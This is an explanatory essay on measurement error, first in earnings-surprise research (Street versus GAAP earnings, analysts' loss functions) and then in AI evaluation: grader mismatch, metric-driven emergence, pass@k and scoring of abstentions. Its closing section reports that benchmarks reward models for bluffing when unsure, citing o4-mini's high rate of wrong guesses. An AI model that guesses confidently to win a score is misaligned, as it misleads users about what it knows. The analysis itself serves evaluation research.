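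Cohen and colleagues first reproduced the trend with 188,732 quarterly results from 1985 to 2003. They compared each actual with the latest analyst forecast from the 90 days before the announcement, and measured returns over the three days around it. Their regressions imply these coefficients:

| Response coefficient | 1985–1991 | 1992–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Street earnings | 0.46 | 1.29 |
| GAAP earnings | 0.41 | 0.59 |
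| Difference | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The researchers then examined the coefficient's two parts, covariance and variance, separately. If investors had come to care more about Street earnings, the covariance between returns and Street surprises should have risen relative to the covariance for GAAP. If I/B/E/S had removed an error, the variance of Street surprises should have fallen.

The variance of non-GAAP surprises fell, with a clear shift in the early 1990s, while the variance of GAAP surprises showed no trend. Both covariances rose over the period. The GAAP covariance was higher throughout, and the gap widened slightly, which by itself would have brought the two coefficients closer together. The growing difference between the coefficients therefore came entirely from the variances.

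The variance would also fall if analysts became better at forecasting Street earnings, so the fall alone is not conclusive. But better forecasting would probably have reduced the variance gradually, and the shift coincided with the redefinition. Cohen and colleagues also considered new accounting rules. The first rule likely to matter took effect in 1995, too late to explain the shift, and such rules would have made GAAP earnings more variable without reducing the variance of Street surprises.

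Their second test, a reverse regression, swaps the two variables and fits the surprise to the return:

reverse coefficient = cov(F + e, R) / var(R)

The variance of the measured surprise no longer appears in the denominator. If e is unrelated to returns, the reverse coefficient is the same with the error as without it, so correcting the actuals cannot create a trend. The coefficients were as follows:

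| Reverse coefficient | 1985–1991 | 1992–2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Street earnings | 0.034 | 0.017 |
| GAAP earnings | 0.037 | 0.021 |

Both roughly halved, and the difference between them did not change significantly. The large divergence in the ordinary coefficients had no counterpart here.

A reverse regression can compare two measures, but it is a poor guide to how strongly investors react, because the reciprocal of its coefficient is only an upper limit on the true response coefficient. For Street earnings after 1991, that limit is about 59, while the ordinary estimate is 1.29. The gap is this large because earnings surprises explain only around 2% of the variation in returns. The reciprocals for the two measures also moved slightly apart after 1998, so some real divergence may have occurred in those years.

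Changes in the sample did not produce the result. The original trend appeared even among 310 companies with data for every quarter from 1989 to 1998, and the findings held when the researchers drew the same number of announcements from each year. Removing the few extreme cases that earlier researchers had blamed weakened the trend but did not eliminate it.

### The GAAP surprise has an error of its own

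The redefinition explains why the gap between the two coefficients grew, but not why there was a gap at all after 1992. Part of the reason is that researchers had no forecasts of GAAP earnings, so they subtracted the Street forecast from the GAAP actual, which created a second mismatch.

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $1.00 a share before stock compensation of $0.20. They therefore expect GAAP earnings of $0.80, and the company reports $0.79. The true GAAP surprise is −$0.01, but subtracting the $1.00 forecast from reported GAAP earnings gives −$0.21. Everyone expected the extra 20 cents of cost, so the share price does not react to it when the company reports it. The formula above describes this kind of error, which makes investors appear less interested in GAAP earnings than they are. The change at I/B/E/S did not remove the error.

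To estimate how much the error mattered, Cohen and colleagues looked only at 1993 to 2003, when the Street actuals should have been sound. The ordinary response coefficient was significantly larger for Street earnings than for GAAP earnings in all eleven years. In the reverse regressions, the difference was significant in only five years, four of them in 1998 or later, but it was also significant when all eleven years were pooled. Investors therefore seemed to respond more to Street earnings, though less clearly than the ordinary method suggests. The reverse regression may also overcorrect, because it removes the effect of genuine one-off items in GAAP earnings along with the error.

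Analysts' forecasts of GAAP earnings, once available, allowed a more direct correction. Bradshaw, Christensen and colleagues (2018), in *Analysts' GAAP earnings forecasts and their implications for accounting research*, used them to recalculate the GAAP surprise and found that the traditional version contained 37% measurement error. If that figure is a share of the variance, it nearly matches the invented example above, where the error makes up 0.6 of 1.6, or 37.5%. After the correction, they still found strong evidence that investors prefer non-GAAP earnings. The apparent surge in that preference in the early 1990s, however, was mostly a product of the redefinition.

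The correction also affected research on companies that reach analysts' forecasts only by excluding costs. Here is an invented case:

| | Forecast | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street earnings | $1.00 | $1.01 | Beat by $0.01 |
| GAAP earnings | $0.80 | $0.82 | Beat by $0.02 |
| Traditional GAAP test | $1.00 (Street) | $0.82 (GAAP) | "Missed" by $0.18 |

This company did better than analysts expected on both definitions, but under the traditional test it appears to have beaten the forecast only by leaving out costs. Bradshaw and colleagues found that 34% of the companies that researchers had traditionally placed in this group did not belong there. The error had also hidden the fact that companies more often exclude temporary costs than recurring ones to reach a forecast.

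### When the excluded items contain news

The simple formula assumes that the excluded items are unrelated to the return. That is reasonable for costs investors expected, but not for the cost of a factory closure they learn about from the announcement. Before the 1990s, I/B/E/S actuals could include both kinds of cost.

If excluded items also move share prices, and remain unrelated to the true Street surprise, the estimated coefficient is a weighted average of two responses:

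estimated b = w × (response to Street surprise) + (1 − w) × (response to excluded items)

The weight w is again var(F) / (var(F) + var(e)), which is 0.625 with the earlier variances. Suppose the true response is 2 for Street surprises and 0.4 for excluded items. The estimate is then 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 1.40, and correcting the actuals would raise it by 43% instead of 60%. If investors responded equally to both, the mismatch would not bias the estimate.

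Reverse regressions can also be biased in this case, because the excluded items now affect the covariance. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the remaining bias would tend to make Street and GAAP earnings diverge. They found no significant divergence, so the bias probably did not produce their result. Their argument requires, among other things, that surprises in excluded items be unrelated to Street surprises.

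Investors react to excluded items. Bratten, Larocque and Yohn (2020), in *On the Informativeness of Unexpected Exclusions from Street Earnings*, studied 100,890 company quarters from 2004 to 2017. They calculated the exclusions analysts expected by subtracting the Street forecast from the GAAP forecast, and treated the rest of the actual exclusions as unexpected. Share prices moved in the same direction as the unexpected exclusions, even after the researchers accounted for the Street surprise, and analysts revised their later forecasts in that direction.

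Each dollar of expected exclusions was associated with $1.08 of GAAP earnings four quarters later, compared with only $0.14 for each dollar of unexpected exclusions. Expected exclusions therefore mostly recur, while the unexpected ones, the only part that is news when the company announces them, mostly fade.

Bratten and colleagues disagree with Bradshaw and colleagues about which exclusions help a company reach its forecast. Bratten and colleagues found that companies were more likely to beat the Street forecast while missing the GAAP forecast when analysts had foreseen an exclusion but misjudged its size. Such exclusions tend to be recurring costs like stock compensation. The disagreement comes partly from how each group identifies temporary costs. Bradshaw and colleagues used the difference between operating earnings and final GAAP earnings. Bratten and colleagues point out that this difference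 can also contain recurring items.

### When the error is related to the true surprise

Excluded items can also be related to F, the true Street surprise. A company whose ordinary business disappoints may close factories in the same quarter, so both F and e are low. The relation reverses when a manager relabels an ordinary cost as a one-off to reach a forecast, because this raises Street earnings and makes the excluded items more negative by the same amount.

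If returns depend only on the true surprise, the estimate as a fraction of the true coefficient is

(var(F) + cov(F, e)) / (var(F) + var(e) + 2 cov(F, e))

With variances of 1 and 0.6 again, this gives:

| Covariance between F and e | Estimate as a share of the true coefficient |
|---|---|
| +0.3 | 59% |
| 0 | 62.5% |
| −0.3 | 70% |
| −0.6 | 100% |
| −0.7 | 150% |

A negative covariance can therefore cancel the bias or reverse it. If the excluded items vary more than the true surprise does, a sufficiently negative covariance can give the estimate the wrong sign. A researcher who has only the measured surprises cannot tell which case applies, because each measured surprise is the sum of F and e. Cohen and colleagues assume a covariance of zero, so their formula does not cover manipulation of this kind.

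### A forecast can be a copy

Forecasts of GAAP earnings solve the problem only if analysts try to predict GAAP earnings. Chen and Koester (2025), in *GAAP Earnings Forecast Quality*, found that many do not. They first studied a tax law change whose effect on GAAP earnings was large and could be estimated. Investors responded to the change promptly, but analysts' GAAP forecasts generally left the effect out.

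They then examined quarterly forecasts from 2004 to 2019, and classed a GAAP forecast as low quality if it equalled the Street forecast but the actual GAAP and Street figures differed. Such forecasts were widespread. This test probably labels some careful forecasts as low quality, since an analyst who foresees no unusual costs should give the same number for both. The evidence from the tax change does not have this weakness, because analysts could have known about the change in advance.

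When a database labels a copied Street forecast as a GAAP forecast, a researcher who subtracts it from a GAAP actual recreates the mismatch that GAAP forecasts were supposed to remove. Chen and Koester found that low-quality forecasts reduced the estimated response to GAAP earnings, as the formula predicts. The forecasts also affected conclusions about whether investors reward companies that reach a target through exclusions. Chen and Koester propose two ways for researchers to reduce these problems.

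Their result also complicates the two studies that relied on GAAP forecasts. Any copied forecasts in the data used by Bradshaw and colleagues would have made investors' preference for non-GAAP earnings look stronger than it was. In Bratten and colleagues' sample, the forecasts implied no exclusions in 44% of the quarters that had them. The researchers treated these exclusions as unforeseen, but some analysts may have expected them and entered the Street forecast twice.

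### Working out which definition an analyst used

Even a Street actual can be the wrong number to check a forecast against if the analyst's definition differs from the majority's. Analysts seldom state their definition in a form that a database records. In *I/B/E/S Reported Actual EPS and Analysts' Inferred Actual EPS*, Brown and Larocque (2013) inferred each analyst's actual from other numbers that the analyst publishes.

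The method, which Bochkay and colleagues later applied to the 2009 change at Thomson Reuters, works just after a company reports its first quarter. An analyst's forecast for the full year then consists of one quarter that has already happened and three that have not:

inferred first-quarter actual = full-year forecast − (second + third + fourth quarter forecasts)

Suppose that after first-quarter results are announced, an analyst forecasts earnings per share of $4.30 for the year and $1.05, $1.10 and $1.20 for the remaining quarters. Subtracting those three quarters from the year gives $0.95 as the analyst's implied figure for the first quarter. If the data provider recorded $1.02, the analyst has probably counted $0.07 of costs that most other analysts left out. If the analyst had forecast $0.94 before the announcement, the forecast error would be +$0.08 against the provider's figure but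 only +$0.01 under the analyst's own definition.

The calculation needs all four numbers to be up to date, because combining an old full-year forecast with new quarterly ones would give a meaningless result. If an analyst rounds each number to the nearest cent, the total rounding error can reach two cents, so a very small difference from the provider's figure may not reflect a different definition. We also can't tell from an inferred actual whether the analyst was aiming at the mean or the median of the possible results.

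### The record of old forecasts can change

I/B/E/S has also changed its records of past forecasts. Its 2009 and 2015 copies of the file of individual annual forecasts differ even for the years that both cover. About 1.72 million forecasts are the same in both, but the later copy omits about 230,000 forecasts that are in the earlier one, adds about 118,000, and gives different values for another 17,000.

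Forecasts in the 2015 copy are more accurate and less biased than in the other copy, so analysts appear to have done better in the same years. The sets of companies recorded as having met or just beaten expectations also differ substantially between the two copies. Estimates of how an analyst's experience or the size of their brokerage affects accuracy differ by more than 30%.

More than half of the additions came from eight brokerages. I/B/E/S publishes notes about such changes but does not name the brokerages it adds or supply the forecasts it deletes, so a researcher cannot reconstruct the earlier file from the later one. The separate file of consensus forecasts changed very little, which makes results based on it easier to reproduce.

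### The same errors in AI evaluation

The earnings formulas apply to AI evaluation whenever a score differs from the quantity a researcher thinks it measures. The consequences depend on whether the difference is random, whether it affects some models more than others, and whether it changes over time.

Suppose an evaluator leaves a random 23 tasks out of a benchmark of 500. Each model's score will move a little up or down, but no model will have a systematic advantage. This noise will make the relation between models' scores and their usefulness to customers look weaker than it is, as it did for share returns. Adding more randomly chosen tasks reduces the noise. That was not possible in the earnings case, because each announcement has only one set of excluded items.

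Random grading mistakes are more of a problem than randomly missing tasks. A grader can only mark correct answers down and wrong answers up, so its errors depend on the model's true performance. If the grader reverses 5% of its judgements at random, a model that is right 90% of the time will score 86%, while one that is right 50% of the time will still score 50%. The ranking stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 40 points to 36.

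A mismatch can reverse a ranking when it lowers one model's score more than another's. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and always uses the required format. Model B answers 84% correctly, but the grader rejects a tenth of its correct answers because they are in a different format. B scores 75.6% and ranks below A. Asking more questions would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

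This can easily happen when a developer did not reward the evaluator's format in training. The mismatch can also exaggerate a real difference if better models tend to follow formats better. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and puts 98% of its correct answers in the expected format, while another is right 70% of the time and does so for 80% of them. Their scores are 88.2% and 56%, so the recorded gap is 32.2 points, although the gap in correct answers is 20.

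**Trends.** Changing the grader can create apparent progress, as the redefinition at I/B/E/S created an apparent change in investors. Suppose an evaluator replaces a strict grader with one that accepts more ways of writing a correct answer, and tests a new model at the same time:

| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60% | 66% |
| New model | not tested | 70% |

The published score rose from 60% to 70%, but the old model's answers score 66% under the new grader, so six of the ten points came from the grader and four from the model. An evaluator can make this comparison with little work by saving the old model's answers and grading them again. Accounting researchers rarely have this option because before the 1990s I/B/E/S did not record which items each analyst had in mind. Cohen and colleagues advise them to leave out data from before 1992.

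## Can the choice of statistic make a good forecaster or a good model look bad?

Analysts can look biased even when they forecast the same profit measure that the data provider records. An analyst who thinks several results are possible has to give one number, and the best number depends on how the evaluator measures errors.

Suppose a company has a 0.3 probability of losing a large customer. If that happens, it will earn $0.40 a share; otherwise it will earn $1.10. The mean is 0.7 × 1.10 + 0.3 × 0.40 = $0.89. The median, which has no more than half of the probability on either side, is $1.10.

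| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error | Average error (actual minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.10, the median | 0.210 | 0.147 | −0.21 |
| $0.89, the mean | 0.294 | 0.103 | 0 |

The median has the smaller average absolute error, and the mean has the smaller average squared error. Over many such companies, an analyst who forecasts the median will be 21 cents too high on average and so will look optimistic, even though this analyst knows the exact odds and is right to the cent 70% of the time. An analyst who forecasts the mean, $0.89, will have an average error of zero but will never be exactly right.

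### The mean for squared error, the median for absolute error

Let x be the forecast, Y the uncertain outcome and m its mean. The average squared error is

E[(x − Y)²] = var(Y) + (x − m)²

The forecaster cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when x equals m. For absolute error, raising the forecast by one cent adds a cent to the error when the outcome is below the forecast and removes a cent when it is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the average error until the forecast reaches the median, where half of the probability lies on each side. In the example, each extra cent between $0.89 and $1.10 reduces the error with probability 0.7 and increases it with probability 0.3, so the average error falls by 0.4 cents.

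Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a scoring rule consistent for a statistic if a forecaster who is asked for that statistic can never expect a better score by reporting something else. In symbols, the rule S, with lower scores being better, is consistent for the statistic T when

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

for every forecast x and every set of beliefs about Y, where t is the value of T under those beliefs. Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. Some statistics have no such rule. One is the mode, the single most likely value, as Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019) explain in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*.

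Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show how misleading an inconsistent rule can be. A "statistician" knew how volatile the asset was each day and predicted the mean. An "optimist" always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error (absolute error divided by the forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
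| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 19.24 |

The pessimist, who knew nothing, narrowly beat the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist won on relative error. The asset's value was usually low but occasionally very high, so its median was only 45.5% of its mean. When the statistician used the same knowledge to predict the median, the absolute error fell to 0.86, well below the pessimist's. Gneiting advises evaluators either to tell forecasters the scoring rule in advance or to ask for a particular statistic and score it with a consistent rule.

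### Reinterpreting analysts' apparent bias

Nobody gives earnings analysts such instructions. Researchers long disagreed about whether analysts' forecasts are too optimistic, and Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, showed that the same 33,548 quarterly forecast errors could support three different answers. The mean error was −0.126% of the share price, which suggests optimism. The median was zero, which suggests no bias. But 48% of the errors were positive and only 40% were negative, which suggests pessimism.

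The three answers differ because large errors were mostly negative and small ones mostly positive. Among errors larger than 1% of the share price, negative ones were 2.5 times as common as positive ones, and these few large errors dominate the mean. Among errors of up to 0.1%, positive ones were 1.63 times as common as negative ones.

Gu and Wu (2003) proposed that analysts try to minimize absolute error and therefore forecast the median. If so, the average error should depend on skewness, meaning how far the possible results stretch in one direction. In the example above, the rare bad outcome lies far below the usual one, so the average error is negative. Gu and Wu found this relation between skewness and average error in actual forecasts.

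Basu and Markov (2004), in *Loss Function Assumptions in Rational Expectations Tests on Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, applied the same idea to a second charge against analysts, that they waste public information. Researchers had usually tested this with an equation of the form

forecast error = a + b × information known in advance

and had treated any b other than zero as waste. They estimated b by least squares, which describes how the mean error varies. Suppose everyone can see which companies are at risk of losing a large customer. An analyst who forecasts medians will have an average error of −$0.21 for those companies and zero for safe ones, so b will differ from zero even though the analyst took the risk into account. The median error is zero in both groups. Basu and Markov reproduced most of the earlier evidence of waste with least squares, but found virtually none with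 least absolute deviations, a method that describes how the median error varies.

This defence depends on an analyst's loss function, meaning how bad the analyst considers each possible error, which no one observes. Both studies assumed that a forecast ten cents too high is as bad for the analyst as one ten cents too low. Markov and Tan (2006) write in *Loss Function Asymmetry and Forecast Optimality* that the arguments for this symmetry are not very strong, and they credit the point to Lambert's 2004 *Discussion of analysts' treatment of non-recurring items in street earnings*. Many practitioners believe that, late in a quarter, analysts prefer forecasts that companies can easily beat. If forecasting too high is three times as bad for an analyst as forecasting too low by the same amount, the best forecast in the example is $0.40, and the average error becomes +$0.49. Analysts with the same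 beliefs about earnings can therefore appear optimistic, unbiased or pessimistic, depending on their loss functions.

Markov and Tan estimated the asymmetry of the loss function separately for 2,489 analysts and tested whether each analyst's forecasts were the best possible under the assumed loss function. If all the analysts' forecasts were, about 5% of the analysts would still fail the test by chance.

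| Assumed cost of an error | Share of analysts who failed |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 11–16% |
| Absolute error | 6–8% |
| Absolute error, with separate costs for high and low forecasts | Less than 5% |

An extra adjustable number makes almost any data look more reasonable, so the last row is weak evidence by itself. Markov and Tan therefore checked whether their estimates were related to analysts' jobs. They found that analysts with similar asymmetry tended to work for the same employer and that those who differed from their employer's norm were more likely to leave, patterns that random noise would not explain.

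Markov and Tan found that forecasting too low generally gave analysts a smaller loss than forecasting too high. Clatworthy, Peel and Pope (2005), in *Are Analysts' Loss Functions Asymmetric?*, reached the opposite conclusion from 79,653 company quarters. They pointed out that the average error should depend only on skewness if analysts minimize absolute error, but should also depend on the variance of errors if the losses are unequal. It did depend on variance, in the direction that implies a larger loss from forecasting too low. Markov and Tan used only forecasts from the second half of each quarter, when analysts have most reason to forecast low, and this may explain part of the conflict. Still, if researchers can't agree on the direction of the asymmetry, they can hardly use it to defend analysts' forecasts as rational. Analysts with a negative mean error may not be optimistic, but finding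 a loss function that makes their errors look rational doesn't prove that they are.

Abarbanell and Lehavy doubted that choosing another loss function would be enough, because it doesn't explain why the errors are lopsided. They traced both the large misses and the surplus of small positive errors to accruals, the non-cash part of profit. The large misses came with unusually negative accruals, and the surplus disappeared when they removed unexpected accruals from reported earnings. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from companies' accounting choices.

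Researchers can sometimes infer which statistic a forecaster had in mind. Dimitriadis and colleagues developed a test for this and applied it to nearly 4,000 answers in a New York Federal Reserve survey that asked people what they expected to earn. The answers were poor forecasts of the mean or median but acceptable forecasts of the mode, so people seem to have reported their most likely income. The Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of economic growth were consistent with forecasts of the mean. The test cannot distinguish the three statistics when the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, because they are then equal.

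### When researchers choose the loss function

When machine learning is used to forecast earnings, researchers choose the loss function, so it is known. Ham (2024), in *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, compared the absolute errors of 3,024 machine-learning models with those of analysts. Nearly 90% of the models did worse than the analysts (80% in the later journal version, *Expectations Matter*). The loss function mattered more than any other design choice, and models trained on absolute error did much better than those trained on squared error.

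Training on absolute error also came out ahead when Ham scored the models by squared error, so the training target closest to the evaluator's formula is not always the best one. Much of the advantage must come from something other than matching the recorded measure, probably that a few extreme earnings figures distort training less when their errors are not squared.

### Sudden gains that come from the metric

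Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long (tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model produces), and the model gets each token right with the same probability, independently of the others. Exact match, a common grading rule, counts an answer as correct only if every token is right. The probability of a correct answer is the per-token accuracy raised to the twentieth power.

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
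|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 adds about one percentage point to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 70. An evaluator who tests increasingly large models will therefore see scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply, even if per-token accuracy improves steadily. In actual answers, errors on different tokens are correlated, which changes the figures but not the general pattern.

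This arithmetic was central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues described tasks on which small models did no better than chance and models above a certain size did far better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the metric. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they found mostly smooth improvement when they plotted the same models' results with continuous measures, but allowed that some jumps could be real.

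Several replies found abrupt changes that a different metric does not remove. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested models on two multiple-choice benchmarks as training progressed. Besides accuracy, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three measures stayed flat until the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved. Accuracy alone therefore did not create the threshold, but the result doesn't establish a sudden jump, since a smooth measure can stay flat and then rise gradually.

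*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show breaks after the change of metric, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticizes Schaeffer and colleagues' test for whether a leap had occurred. A series of four successive models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not meet their threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

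The 2023 criticism showed how a metric can create a leap, but not that every reported leap arose this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably concludes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives a change of metric, prompt and selection of test items. A leap in exact match can still matter when the metric causes it. An account number with one wrong digit is useless, so someone who needs account numbers gains a great deal when exact match rises from 12% to 82%. But it would be a mistake to infer from such a leap that something equally sudden happened inside the model.

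### One try or eight

Two models can also change places when an evaluator allows more attempts. Model A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others. Model B has a 30% chance on every task, and its attempts are independent. With k attempts at each task, the expected share of tasks solved at least once, pass@k, is the average over tasks of

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance of solving that task in one attempt.

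| Attempts per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% |
| 4 | 50% | 76% |
| 8 | 50% | 94% |

Model A is more useful to someone who will read one answer and cannot check it. Model B is more useful for a programming task with automatic tests, where a user can generate eight programs and keep one that passes. If the evaluator instead requires all eight attempts to succeed, A still scores 50% and B scores less than 0.01%.

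### Does reinforcement learning add ability or reliability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models less like B and more like A. They compared publicly available models before this training (the base models) and after it, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

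The success rates on individual problems explain the reversal. After training, more problems had a rate near 1, fewer had a low rate such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more had a rate of 0. Given enough attempts, a base model could solve almost all the problems that its trained version solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made existing ability more reliable but added no new kinds of reasoning. By contrast, a model trained on worked answers from a stronger model beat its base model at every number of attempts.

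An observed rate of 0 does not prove that a model cannot solve a problem. A model with a 0.1% chance per attempt will solve a problem within 256 attempts only 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random text would contain a correct solution. What they call the boundary of a model's reasoning therefore depends on how many attempts an evaluator can run.

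*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and that hundreds of attempts make lucky answers more likely. When it counted only attempts with both correct reasoning and a correct answer, reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning for the hardest problems that each model solved. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. These samples are small. The programming results are stronger evidence against lucky guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models overtook the trained ones there too. Lucky guesses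 may explain part of the pattern in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

Later work has mostly supported a narrower version of the original claim. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mainly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve, but notes that some researchers see large gains in areas where the base model had little training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites evidence from Morris and colleagues (2026) that the training may work more by activating abilities the base model already has than by adding knowledge.

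This may be because the training algorithm learns from answers that the model produces, typically a handful per problem. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and writes eight answers, all eight will be wrong 92% of the time. Every answer then earns a reward of 0, so the algorithm has no basis for favoring one over another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about problems at the edge of a model's ability, and argues that training on a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can overcome the obstacle. It proposes counting a gain as new ability only if the trained model solves problems that the base model could not solve with the same large number of attempts.

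By that standard, the methods Yue and colleagues tested mostly added reliability, which the training rewarded, since its target is success on a single attempt. They didn't show that reinforcement learning in general is limited to this. Letting the model write 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved its results over many attempts, and they left open whether a model trained on a much larger scale would eventually surpass the base model.

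## How does the scoring of wrong answers and abstentions decide which model looks honest?

A model that does not know an answer can guess, or it can abstain, for example by replying "I don't know". Most people would call the second reply more honest. Most benchmarks, however, score an abstention and a failed guess the same, at zero, and guesses sometimes succeed. A model that bluffs can therefore outscore one that admits its ignorance, even when the two know the same facts. (A wrong guess is an error but not necessarily a lie, which means asserting something one believes to be false.)

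### Why guessing pays when an abstention scores zero

If a correct answer earns 1 point and every other reply earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns about 0.003 points on average.

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. They assume that the number of possible replies is finite and that at least one reply other than an abstention is correct. The replies' chances of being correct then add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has a chance above zero, and giving it is better than abstaining.

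OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and not much. WildBench's ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so "I don't know" can score below a partly false answer. The programming benchmark SWE-bench gives a faulty patch and an admission of uncertainty the same score. The paper concludes that adding a few tests of uncertainty will not be enough while the main scoreboards reward lucky guesses.

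Some benchmarks also report calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure made-up answers. A model that always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero if all its answers are wrong, and the worst possible calibration error if they are all right, even though it then makes nothing up.

### The error penalty and the correctness threshold

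An evaluator can discourage guessing by subtracting L points for each wrong answer. Answering then earns, on average,

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

and abstaining still earns 0. Answering is better when

p > L / (1 + L) = t

where t is the correctness threshold.

| Penalty for a wrong answer, L | Correctness threshold, t |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

An evaluator can create the same incentive by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Answering earns p on average and abstaining earns t, so the threshold is still t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the penalty version. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t, an error loses t and an abstention earns 0.

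All three versions rank models identically, but their scores are easy to misread. With a threshold of 75%, a model that abstains on every question scores 0.75 in the second version and 0 in the other two. A model that scores 0.70 in the second version would therefore have done better by never answering, even though 0.70 may look like a good score.

Penalizing errors is an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite work on it from 1970. They propose that evaluators also state the scoring rule alongside each question, which makes the rubric open. No single penalty suits every question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. With an open rubric, the evaluator can vary the penalty and check whether the model abstains more as the penalty rises.

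### The same answers under three rules

In an invented test of 100 questions, model A answers all of them and gets 40 right. Model B answers 50, gets 35 right, and abstains on the other 50.

| | Model A | Model B | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 40 / 60 / 0 | 35 / 15 / 50 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Accuracy (L = 0) | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| Score at L = 1 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
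| Score at L = 3 | −140 | −10 | 0 |

A has the higher accuracy, but B scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds one ninth of a point. B is still ahead at a penalty of 1, and at a penalty of 3 both score below a model that never answers. A model's total is positive only if the percentage of its answers that are right is above the threshold. That percentage is 40% for A and 70% for B, so B's total turns negative once the threshold passes 70%.

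A and B may know exactly the same things. If B had to guess on the 50 questions it declined and got five of them right, it would also finish with 40 right and 60 wrong. What the scores say about honesty therefore depends on the rule that each developer used in training:

| Rule in training | Rule in the evaluation | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | L = 1 | A scores −20 | A guesses when unsure, as its training rewarded. It may still judge its own chances correctly. |
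| L = 1 | L = 1 | A scores −20 | A overestimates its chances or did not learn the rule. |
| L = 1 | L = 0 | B scores 35, A scores 40 | B leaves out unlikely guesses. It may know as much as A. |
| L = 1 | L = 3 | B scores −10 | B may correctly be giving answers that are 50 to 75% likely to be right. |
| L = 3 | L = 3 | B scores −10 | B may be overconfident, since it should have answered only above 75%. |

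The last result is weak evidence on its own. If each of B's 50 answers had a 75% chance of being right, B would still get 35 or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

In the first, third and fourth rows, the evaluator's rule differs from the training rule, just as the GAAP actual differed from the profit that analysts were forecasting. The scores still matter to users, because someone who loses three points' worth of value from each error should avoid both models as they stand. But the evaluator cannot tell from the score whether the model misjudges what it knows or is following a different rule.

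The two OpenAI models described earlier, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, show the same pattern. Kalai and colleagues tested both on SimpleQA's factual questions, first without stating a rule and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No rule stated: right / wrong / no answer | 16.0% / 20.8% / 63.2% | 20.6% / 76.8% / 2.6% |
| Told never to abstain: right / wrong / no answer | 21.8% / 76.7% / 1.5% | 20.2% / 79.3% / 0.4% |

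Once both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower score in the first test reflected how often it abstained.

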